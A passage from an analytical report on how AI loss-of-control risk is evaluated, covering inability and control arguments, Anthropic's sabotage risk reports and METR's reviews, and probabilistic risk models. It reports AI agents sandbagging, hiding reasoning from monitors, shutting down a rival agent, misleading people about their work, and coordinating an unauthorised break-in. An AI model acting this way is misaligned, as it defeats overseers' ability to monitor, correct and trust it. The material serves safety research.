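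| Long-horizon planning | 851 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods.

Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control. Even this small share is an overestimate, because 813 of the questions concern misalignment, and most of those come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Without the misalignment questions, 31 remain.

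The zeros are probably right, since multiple-choice questions are a poor way to test self-replication. But the comparison with experts can't fully confirm them. If the sample of 597 questions included none on evading oversight, the comparison couldn't show whether Gemini would have classified such a question correctly.

The choice of benchmarks limits the finding more. All six consist mainly of written questions. Prandi and colleagues chose five because companies often report them and one because it was new and designed by experts. They left out coding benchmarks, and specialised evaluations by organisations such as METR were outside their scope. The count therefore shows that the scores companies most often publicise are nearly useless for judging loss of control. Other tests for it do exist, including RepliBench and AISI's cyber ranges.

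Together, benchmarks for agents cover more, but *AgentAtlas* (2026) examined 15 of them and found that each tests only one part of an agent's behaviour. Some of the best known mainly report whether the agent finished its task, not whether it asked for permission, refused or stopped when it should have. Bouke found the same omission in evaluations meant for loss of control, only a fifth of which treated both safe stopping and forbidden outcomes as main results.

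### Making a result more credible

A model's failure on a test of a dangerous ability is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if testers first fine-tuned it on similar tasks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers do this in the near term. This fine-tuning requires at least one correct demonstration, though. Testers can easily write one for installing a model on a server, but they have no example of an AI system evading a search for a month. For such steps, they can fine-tune the model on the parts and hope that the improvement carries over to the whole.

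Testers can also vary the tools and access they give the model. Grey and Segerie suggest running the same test at different levels, from the minimum to everything that might help. If a model fails even with everything, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure in a single run with default settings. If it succeeds only with everything, the testers have learned which tools or access to restrict.

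More realistic environments help with both overly tidy tasks and models' awareness that they are being tested. OpenAI researchers have tried taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write its own. The conversation is real up to that point, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* also points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't yet do. A well-informed model could therefore suspect a test just because it was offered such a job, however realistic the environment. Testers who can't remove this suspicion can at least measure it and publish the result alongside the test score.

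Shortcuts are easier to fix. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends keeping the scoring software out of the agent's reach, generating new secret problems for every run and preventing anything from carrying over between attempts. Evaluators have to check for shortcuts again whenever the task, the scorer or the surrounding software changes.

A human baseline gives a score a meaning outside the test. If we know that a model solved tasks that take an expert eight hours, and not just that it solved 60% of tasks, we can compare the result with a step in a scenario. Whether a model is "better than humans", and by how much, depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over ordinary people was twice its lead over coached debaters. For a power-seeking scenario, the most useful comparison would often be with the people whose job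 is to stop the model, such as a security team working on the same network.

The strongest check is to compare test results with what the same models do in real use. Uuk and colleagues could not include this kind of validity in their ratings because no accepted standard exists for the properties they studied. The comparison is already possible for ordinary work, and the records from Google and OpenAI that Naam used are an early attempt. A developer could go further by recording before release what it predicts from its tests, such as how often agents will exceed their permissions per million tasks, and then publishing the actual rate. Over time, this would show which tests deserve weight. This method can't validate tests of the most severe scenarios, because people might not detect such an event or recover from it. For those scenarios, analysts have to rely on tests of the earlier steps, where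 failures are more frequent and people can still correct them.

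## Arguing from what a model cannot do

Before releasing a model, a developer has to argue from imperfect test results that the release is safe enough. Most developers have argued that the model isn't good enough at something it would need to do to cause harm. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They require the model to be incapable of the harm even if nobody tries to stop it, so a model that fails only because a filter blocks it doesn't qualify.

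For a power-seeking scenario, the argument goes like this:

1. The scenario requires capability C.
2. Test T is no harder than the real task for which the scenario requires C.
3. The model fails T under strong elicitation.
4. A margin covers any improvement before the next test.
5. So the scenario is not yet open to this model.

Failing a test implies failing the real task only if the test is no harder than the task. A test's lack of realism can therefore be an advantage when it makes the test easier. AISI's cyber ranges have no security team, so success on them is weak evidence that a model could attack a company that has one. Failure is stronger evidence that it couldn't, because a model that can't get through a network without a security team is unlikely to get through the same network with one.

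A developer can occasionally rule out a capability without testing for it. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it can't process audio. Hardly any of the capabilities in power-seeking scenarios can be ruled out this way.

### How each premise can fail

The model may have another route through the scenario that does not require C. If several routes lead to the same step, the developer has to show that the model would fail on every one. The argument is therefore strongest when every route requires C. However, Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for checking that a list of routes or capabilities is complete.

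To address this problem, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) write out a full inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, together with the objections to each step, which they call defeaters. They advise developers to test the easiest dangerous attacks first, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that people and models find the same things hard. In Palisade's replication experiments, Claude Opus 4 always broke into the server but rarely ended up with a working copy, even though most engineers would find installing software on a server much easier than breaking into it.

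Goemans and colleagues also accept that nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance. They propose that developers watch for such attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. This may be sensible, but it is no longer an inability argument.

The test may also be harder than the real task in a way that the tester overlooked. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy range, which tested one model at a time. In July 2026, however, hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face together. It is unclear how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed, but its failure on the range would have been poor grounds for ruling out a break-in.

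The choice of tests can also be biased. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on. An outside review of the tasks would help, provided the reviewers can also propose their own.

Weak elicitation or sandbagging could cause a model to fail a capability test. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a developer could rule out sandbagging by showing that the model is incapable of it. But they add that this argument is circular if the test is for one of the abilities that sandbagging requires. For example, a test of whether a model can plan a deception would have this problem.

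A few failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. To bring that upper limit below 1%, a tester would need roughly 370 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a step that a model can retry hundreds of times unnoticed.

The margin is the hardest part to justify, because a score of zero doesn't show how close the model came. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did in every completed run. Scores for partial progress can give better warning. In Palisade's experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely produced a working copy but reached most of the milestones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually succeeded.

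Balesni and colleagues propose that developers test at regular intervals of general capability, measured for example by the computing power used in training, and run extra tests after an unexpected jump. Goemans and colleagues propose setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model is treated as dangerous well before it is. This safety margin is mainly for cases where someone outside the company gets more capability out of the model than the testers did. If that uses up the whole margin, none is left to cover a more capable model next quarter.

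### Stealth and awareness as a bottleneck

For power-seeking, Balesni and colleagues propose a capability that nearly every route might need. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and they divide its risk into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the model can't scheme, or that the last is small because the model couldn't do serious damage even if it schemed. The second argument relies on tests of skills such as hacking and replication, and scores on these tests have risen quickly. The first relies on the model lacking a more basic ability, which Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning. Given a goal and a strong incentive, a model with this ability would realise that its overseers could stop it from reaching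 the goal. It would then decide to play along for now, evade or disempower them, or change what they want, and would succeed in doing so.

A model's ability to scheme matters less if the model can use it only by reasoning openly. Balesni and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning that a monitor can easily read in the model's output, reasoning that is disguised in the output, and reasoning that doesn't appear there at all. If a model can scheme only with the first kind, its developer can still hope to catch it.

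An argument that a model is unable to scheme doesn't rule out harm that a person plans. Someone might, for example, train a model to insert flaws into important software, and the model could carry out the plan even if it couldn't have thought of it.

Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), target this bottleneck. A model that can't tell that people are overseeing it, or can't act unnoticed, would have trouble with almost any plan that depends on concealment. The models they tested failed the situational awareness tests, and the study did well in Uuk and colleagues' ratings, so the third premise had unusually good support for those models.

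That support does not extend to later models without new tests. *EvalDetectBench* found that newer models are better at telling tests from real use, which is one part of situational awareness. The models that Google DeepMind tested in 2025 may have failed for reasons that no longer apply. It would be unsafe to assume that GPT-6 Astra would fail the same tests, or that success at spotting tests proves it would pass them all.

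### Anthropic's pilot report of 2025

Anthropic tried out a full argument of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine pathways, including a model copying itself out of the company and operating independently, keeping a rogue deployment running inside the company, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments.

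METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed three general claims about Claude Opus 4 that counted against all nine pathways.

| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | What it concerns | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Capability | Agree |
| On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to | Capability | Mostly agree |
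| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions | Alignment | Mostly agree |

Anthropic also cited its safeguards, but its argument relied heavily on the two capability claims. If the model couldn't hide its reasoning, Anthropic's monitors would probably notice a plot, and its tests of the model's goals would be harder to fool. The alignment claim therefore depended partly on a capability claim.

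METR objected to this step. It thought a model might hide a misaligned goal without reasoning about hiding it, because training could have made this almost instinctive. Anthropic had at first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. A model that learns not to write down thoughts about hiding a goal could pass both the monitoring and the alignment tests. METR also thought that the model might recognise tests without writing anything about them, and that Anthropic had therefore overstated how far it could trust its alignment assessment.

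Despite these serious objections, METR agreed that the risk was low. It gave the model's limited capabilities as a main reason, along with experience of earlier models. A hidden goal would have been much less dangerous in a model that couldn't reliably work alone for an hour.

METR also had doubts about the capability evidence. It noted that Claude Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks with very expensive software around it, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR didn't think this changed the conclusion, since the margin in 2025 was large enough that the model would probably still be far below the level needed for dangerous sabotage.

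Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be unreliable, because the company would then use it less and trust it with less. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity, or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving.

The level of ability needed to cause harm was less clear than the level measured. METR found that Anthropic had not explained how complex the harmful actions would have to be, mainly for sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. The complexity needed for both depends on a company's precautions. METR thought that such sabotage could conceivably be within reach of models at the time if a company took no precautions. A developer that doesn't know how much ability a harm takes cannot argue that its model is unable to cause it, even if it has measured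 the model's ability precisely.

Besides reading Anthropic's report, METR received unredacted documents, written answers to its questions and an internal critique, and interviewed one employee. But it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more training the new model had received. Those estimates helped support the claim that the model's abilities had not jumped. Anthropic changed the report in response to METR, and METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three.

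Anthropic could not have repeated the capability claim about long tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, which by early 2026 could complete four-hour tasks about 80% of the time on METR's tests. METR had advised Anthropic to develop ways of establishing an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Tests that do this would have to be long as well as hard, so collecting enough failures would be expensive.

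Anthropic's next such report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

### The August 2026 report

By August 2026, Anthropic had changed the structure of its case. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, only one of which is mainly about what the models can do.

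| Claim | Content | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | Alignment |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that depends on context is low | Alignment |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
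| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Whether the scenarios are complete |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers is low | Tampering by people |

Counting claims doesn't show how much each contributes, but the wording has also become more cautious. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 was not capable of reliably hiding its actions on complex tasks. In 2026 it said that strong covert capabilities, which appear to mean skill at acting unnoticed, were unlikely. The claim that the model was unreliable on long tasks is no longer one of the main ones.

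Much depends on Claim 3, because Anthropic is only moderately confident in its safeguards if misalignment is pervasive and nobody knows about it. It supports the claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each argument alone, and "very unlikely" on the basis of all four together. Combining them this way is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent. But the alignment assessment and the evidence from earlier models could both be misleading for the same reason, if the models behaved well only because they recognised tests.

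Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It lists among its limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. These are doubts about elicitation and about the margin. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that Anthropic thinks a model may sandbag for an innocent reason, because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly. A test of deception would then underestimate a well-intentioned model's ability, and the model might still be able to deceive if its intentions changed.

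Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, from the Japanese technology site ITmedia, attributes the change mainly to behaviour in tests and partly to cyber results. In one test, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. In some cases it also misled people about the quality of its work. These were artificial situations meant to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The change still fits the new structure of the argument, because evidence about what a model is inclined to do matters more when a developer can rely less on what the model cannot do.

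METR published its review of this section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

Working from the report alone, the reviewers could judge whether the reasoning held together, but they could not independently check whether the tests had drawn out the models' full abilities or whether the safeguards performed as Anthropic described. This limit matters more than it would have in 2025, because an outsider with access to a model can test a claim about its abilities, but checking a company's internal safeguards requires access to the company. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact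 the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

They expect later reviews to have different terms. METR had far more access in November for a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

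### Means, motive and opportunity

A company's case for one model doesn't show what agents inside the whole industry could do. To address that, METR's early 2026 assessment of four leading companies' internal models asked what the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. These questions correspond to means, motive and opportunity in a criminal investigation. An agent needs all three to carry out a harmful action, so evidence that one is missing can make up for uncertainty about the other two.

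METR found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

An agent could have a motive to start a small deployment without having a lasting ambition for power. It might simply be trying to get more computing power for a task it was struggling with. The finding of a plausible motive is therefore compatible with METR's statement that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

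Since METR did not rule out motive, and did not rule out that a minimal deployment could get started, most of the reassurance comes from one missing capability. The agents weren't good enough at staying hidden and resisting people who were trying to remove them. As an inability argument, it looks like this:

| Premise | In METR's case | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario requires C | A large, lasting rogue deployment must survive a search | Strong, provided that the company does search |
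| T is no harder than the real task | Benchmarks, open-ended challenges and company information stand in for a real search | A matter of judgement |
| The model fails T | Significantly weaker results on stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries | Broad evidence, but no single score |
| A margin covers improvement | More robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months | METR itself expected the margin to shrink |

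METR's conclusion in the first row applies only during an active investigation, which a company starts only when somebody suspects something. The conclusion does not address how long a small deployment could run before anyone noticed, or how much harm it could do in that time. A few agents that slightly altered the next model's training data might not need to grow in number or survive for long to cause harm.

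The Hugging Face attack in July loosely fits both parts of the conclusion. The agents coordinated without permission, which suggests they could easily start something unsanctioned. They weren't trying very hard to hide, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have withstood a determined search.

A second inability supports the safeguards. METR judged that monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. According to METR, the design of each company's most capable model made long chains of reasoning impossible without writing them down. This inability follows from how the models are built, which is rare. That makes it a firmer basis for argument than a failed test, but a company could remove it by changing the design of its next model.

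### When the capability arrives

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model can scheme at 5%, the chance that it would scheme if it could at 20%, and the chance of serious harm if it did at 10%. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of serious harm from scheming. If new tests show that the model certainly can scheme, the risk rises to 2%, even though the model's willingness to scheme and the strength of the safeguards may not have changed. To get back to 0.1%, the developer would have to make the product of the other two factors 20 times smaller. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the lack of one capability can lower a risk estimate.

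Balesni and colleagues offer two kinds of replacement. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might try to cause harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. The developer supports this claim by having a team attack the safeguards as a hostile model would. The team must be at least as good at this as the model, must want to succeed, and must test the same safeguards that the developer will use. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model wouldn't try to cause harm. Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind alignment arguments too immature for a main argument and use them only as support.

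Control therefore still needs evidence about capability, but the developer only has to show that the model can't beat these particular safeguards, not that it would fail if nobody resisted it. This argument can cover a much more capable model, but it no longer applies if the developer weakens a safeguard, gives the model wider access or makes an exception for an urgent project. It also becomes harder to support as models approach the skill of the people who test the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues add that developers have strong incentives to keep a model on the market, even when their own emergency plan calls for withdrawing it.

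Developers of open-weight models have even fewer other safety arguments to rely on. They can't effectively take a released model offline or make other people run its safeguards. They also can't rely for long on the model's good behaviour in tests, because the alignment arguments assume that nobody later modifies the model in a way that makes scheming more likely, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do that.

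## Turning test scores into probabilities

An inability argument stops working once the model acquires the missing capability. The developer then needs to know how likely the scenario is and how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. Developers can't read either directly from test scores, because solving 70% of a benchmark's tasks doesn't imply a 70% chance of any particular behaviour outside the benchmark.

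### Carlsmith's six premises

The simplest probability model multiplies a chain of probabilities set by judgement and uses no test scores. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

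| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build systems that plan, understand what power would bring them, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
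| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision. Low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

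Several critics think this kind of model produces probabilities that are too low. People are often reluctant to call anything 95% likely, so each extra premise tends to pull the product down. If six premises should each get 90% and a cautious person gives each 80%, the product falls from 53% to 26%, although no single answer was far off. People may also judge the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where companies have already deployed many systems that seek power, the later premises are more likely than they seem today.

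Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires all six conditions, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe could happen rather than what it would take to make one extremely unlikely. The choice of question can matter a great deal. If safety requires five things to go right and each has an 85% chance, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 56%.

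Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many conditions. He also added versions with fewer premises and versions that argue for a good outcome. He adjusted his estimates somewhat for earlier premises, putting the fourth at 65% because accepting the second and third makes it much more likely. But the total is still a lower bound, as both the critics and Carlsmith say, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

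None of the six probabilities comes from a test score, which was reasonable at the time. Two years later, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) still found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems, and some of the researchers interviewed for it said that test results were only a small part of their reasons for concern. But it is now hard to update the chain with new evidence about capabilities. If tests made the first premise certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. A higher hacking score might also make the fifth premise more likely, but the chain has no rule for how much.

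### From a benchmark to an estimate of harm

One way to turn test scores into probabilities is to ask experts. An earlier study led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, did this with Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The experts considered which tasks a model could solve and estimated the probability that an attacker with that model would complete a particular step of an attack.

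In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built this idea into a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
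3. Estimate a baseline for each of these without AI, from past cases, intelligence on real attackers and expert review.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that say something about how much AI would change these numbers.
5. Ask experts for the new values at a given score, each with a most likely value and a range.
6. Combine the estimates by drawing random values from the ranges many times.

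The expected damage per year is the product of the four quantities in the second step. If 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to six and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $57.6 million. That is nearly three times as much, although none of the quantities doubled. A test that measured only the success rate would have missed more than half of the increase.

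### Steps that share a cause

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on several steps, which are rarely independent. Touzet and colleagues argue that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. SaferAI's models represent the dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain factor and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes.

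A small network needs only three nodes. The first is whether a company's security team is alert. The second is whether a model breaks into the company's servers, and the third is whether it then stays there for a month. An alert team makes both of the model's steps harder, so an arrow runs from the first node to each of the others. (Another arrow runs from breaking in to staying, because the model can't stay if it never got in.)

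| Security team | Chance of this | Model breaks in | Model stays, if it got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Not alert | 50% | 80% | 70% |

The model's average chance of breaking in is 50%, and the average of the two figures for staying is 40%. Multiplying these gives 20%. The network gives

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.29, or 29%.

The difference arises because a successful break-in is evidence that the team isn't alert. Four in five successful break-ins happen when the team isn't alert, so once the model is inside, the chance that the team is alert falls from 50% to 20%. The model's chance of staying is then 58%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of breaking in gives a 29% chance that the model does both.

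The error grows quickly with more steps. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time against a careless team and 10% of the time against an alert one, each has an average rate of 50%. Treating them as independent gives about a 6% chance that all four succeed, but the correct figure is about 33%. When the steps are alternative routes to the same goal, a shared cause lowers the model's chance of success, because an alert team tends to block all of them. If the two steps in the table were separate ways to get a server, with the same percentages, the chance that at least one worked would be 61%, compared with 70% if they were independent.

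An analyst rarely knows any of these inputs exactly. If the chance of an alert team could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the answer in the three-node example ranges from 45% down to 13%. With dozens of uncertain inputs, nobody can work through the combinations by hand, so a computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of results instead of a single number. Touzet and colleagues also suggest copulas, mathematical functions that link uncertain quantities so that high values tend to occur together. Copulas could be useful for linking, for example, the number of attacks and the damage from each.

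### What the cyber models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used scores from Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, and took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated total risk. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained most of the increase. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, attempts or successful attempts, or the amount of damage. Neither beginners nor skilled groups consistently benefited more from AI.

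Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models, discussed where they disagreed, and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so their estimates varied most for the most capable AI systems.

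Human experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. The models' probabilities closely followed the human ones, but when estimating quantities, the models often predicted a much smaller effect from AI. They also put the total risk lower than the humans did, and this gap widened with harder tasks. The models were less uncertain than the humans, especially about very capable AI.

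There is some reason to doubt that confidence, because simulated experts that run on the same language model share its training and blind spots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people with different careers. This matters because the human experts covered only one scenario. The results for the other eight depend largely on the language models, although one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values. Nobody knows whether the human or simulated experts were closer to the truth, because there is little data on how much damage AI has added to real attacks.

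Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The numbers also describe the AI systems of 2025. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the estimates for a system that solves every task are probably now more relevant than those for 2025 systems. But once several models can solve a whole benchmark, this method assigns them all the same risk, however much they differ on harder targets.

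### From criminals to models that act for themselves

SaferAI designed its method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but Murray and colleagues have tested it extensively only on cyber misuse. They accept that the method may need adaptations for other risks. Applying it to power-seeking requires several.

The first problem is that power-seeking by AI has no useful baseline. Criminals attacked hospitals and banks long before they had AI, so an analyst can ask how much AI adds to the risk of those attacks. Without AI there is no power-seeking by AI, so the baseline is zero and a ratio to it is meaningless. The analyst has to estimate the absolute risk instead. The incidents of 2026 help a little, but the reports on them don't provide a rate.

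Power-seeking scenarios have no human attacker whose numbers and habits experts can estimate. The closest substitute is the number of agent runs multiplied by the share that give the agent both a reason and an opportunity to exceed its limits. The Hugging Face case suggests that runs with impossible tasks would make up a large part of that share.

Whether the agent tries must then have a node of its own. In a misuse model, the criminal has already decided to attack, and the experts estimate how many such people there are. An agent's propensity has no equivalent in those estimates. Suppose that a company runs a million agents a year and 1% of them get an impossible task. If one in 1,000 of those agents tries to get out of its environment and 5% of the tries succeed, the company should expect

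1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 escapes a year.

If one in 100 makes an attempt, the estimate is five a year. Propensity measured on solvable tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a more precise hacking score would barely improve this estimate.

Propensity may also depend on capability, since a system with a better chance of success has more reason to try. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is capable of taking over a server, and that it would try 10% of the time if it is capable and 1% of the time if it isn't. The risk that it is capable and tries is 10% of 30%, or 3%. Multiplying 30% by the overall chance that it tries, 3.7%, gives only 1.1%, because this treats capability and propensity as independent. The analyst needs an arrow from capability to propensity, and a separate measurement of propensity for each case to put in the table.

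Agents can influence one another too. An average of 0.5 escapes a year could mean one agent escaping every two years, or 50 agents escaping together once a century. The second is much more dangerous, because 50 agents can divide up the work. A network that treats each run as separate would give the same average in both cases.

Errors in the tests can have a shared cause as well. If a model recognises that it is being tested, it might both hide its abilities and behave unusually well, so its capability and propensity scores would both be too low. An analyst can add a node for test recognition, with arrows to both scores, but has to guess its probability.

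Another difficulty is that hardly any experts have as much experience of models acting against their developers as security specialists have of criminal attacks, and nobody has any experience of the severe scenarios. A security specialist has seen hundreds of attacks and can sometimes learn whether a forecast was right.

### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a score that does not use expert estimates. The score combines 29 sets of test tasks under three factors. The tasks measure 13 aspects of a model on a scale from 0 to 1.

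| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy (seeking approval at the cost of truth or safety) | Choose whether to take a power-related action when no task requires it |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyber skills, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Find a model's files, copy them to another machine and start them |
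| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Give a monitor a harmless-sounding reason for deleting a script |

Each factor is the average of its aspects, and the loss-of-control score is the product of the factors:

LoC = M × C × E.

A model with M = 0.4, C = 0.6 and E = 0.4 would score 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they think the danger requires all three at once. If any factor is zero, the score is zero, whereas a sum could give a very capable model a high score even if it had no bad motive. They draw on theories in criminology and psychology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. They argue that a model with a strong motive and great ability is still controllable if it can't get past its monitors.

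That logic doesn't extend to the averages inside each factor. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for cyber skills, 0.9 for weapons knowledge and 0 for autonomy. Its capability score is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.6,

although a scenario that requires it to work alone is impossible. If M and E are both 0.5, its loss-of-control score is 0.15, close to the highest that Huang and colleagues found for any real model. The average can also be too low. A model that scores 1 for deception and 0 for the other four kinds of evasion gets an E of only 0.2, even if deception alone would be enough to fool the monitor. An average therefore represents neither steps that are all required nor routes of which one is enough.

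Huang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by scoring each scenario using only the aspect of each factor that it involves. But the scores still contain averages at a lower level, since autonomy combines a test of self-replication with a test of fixing software. The method also has no proper place for a second capability when a scenario needs two separate ones.

The product is an index, not a probability. It combines the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly with the share of choices it changes under threat, and neither is the chance of an event in the world. If the testers replaced their weapons questions with harder ones, C and the final score would fall even though the model hadn't changed. The study's results also show the difference, since Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated scenarios but no model's loss-of-control score was above 0.17.

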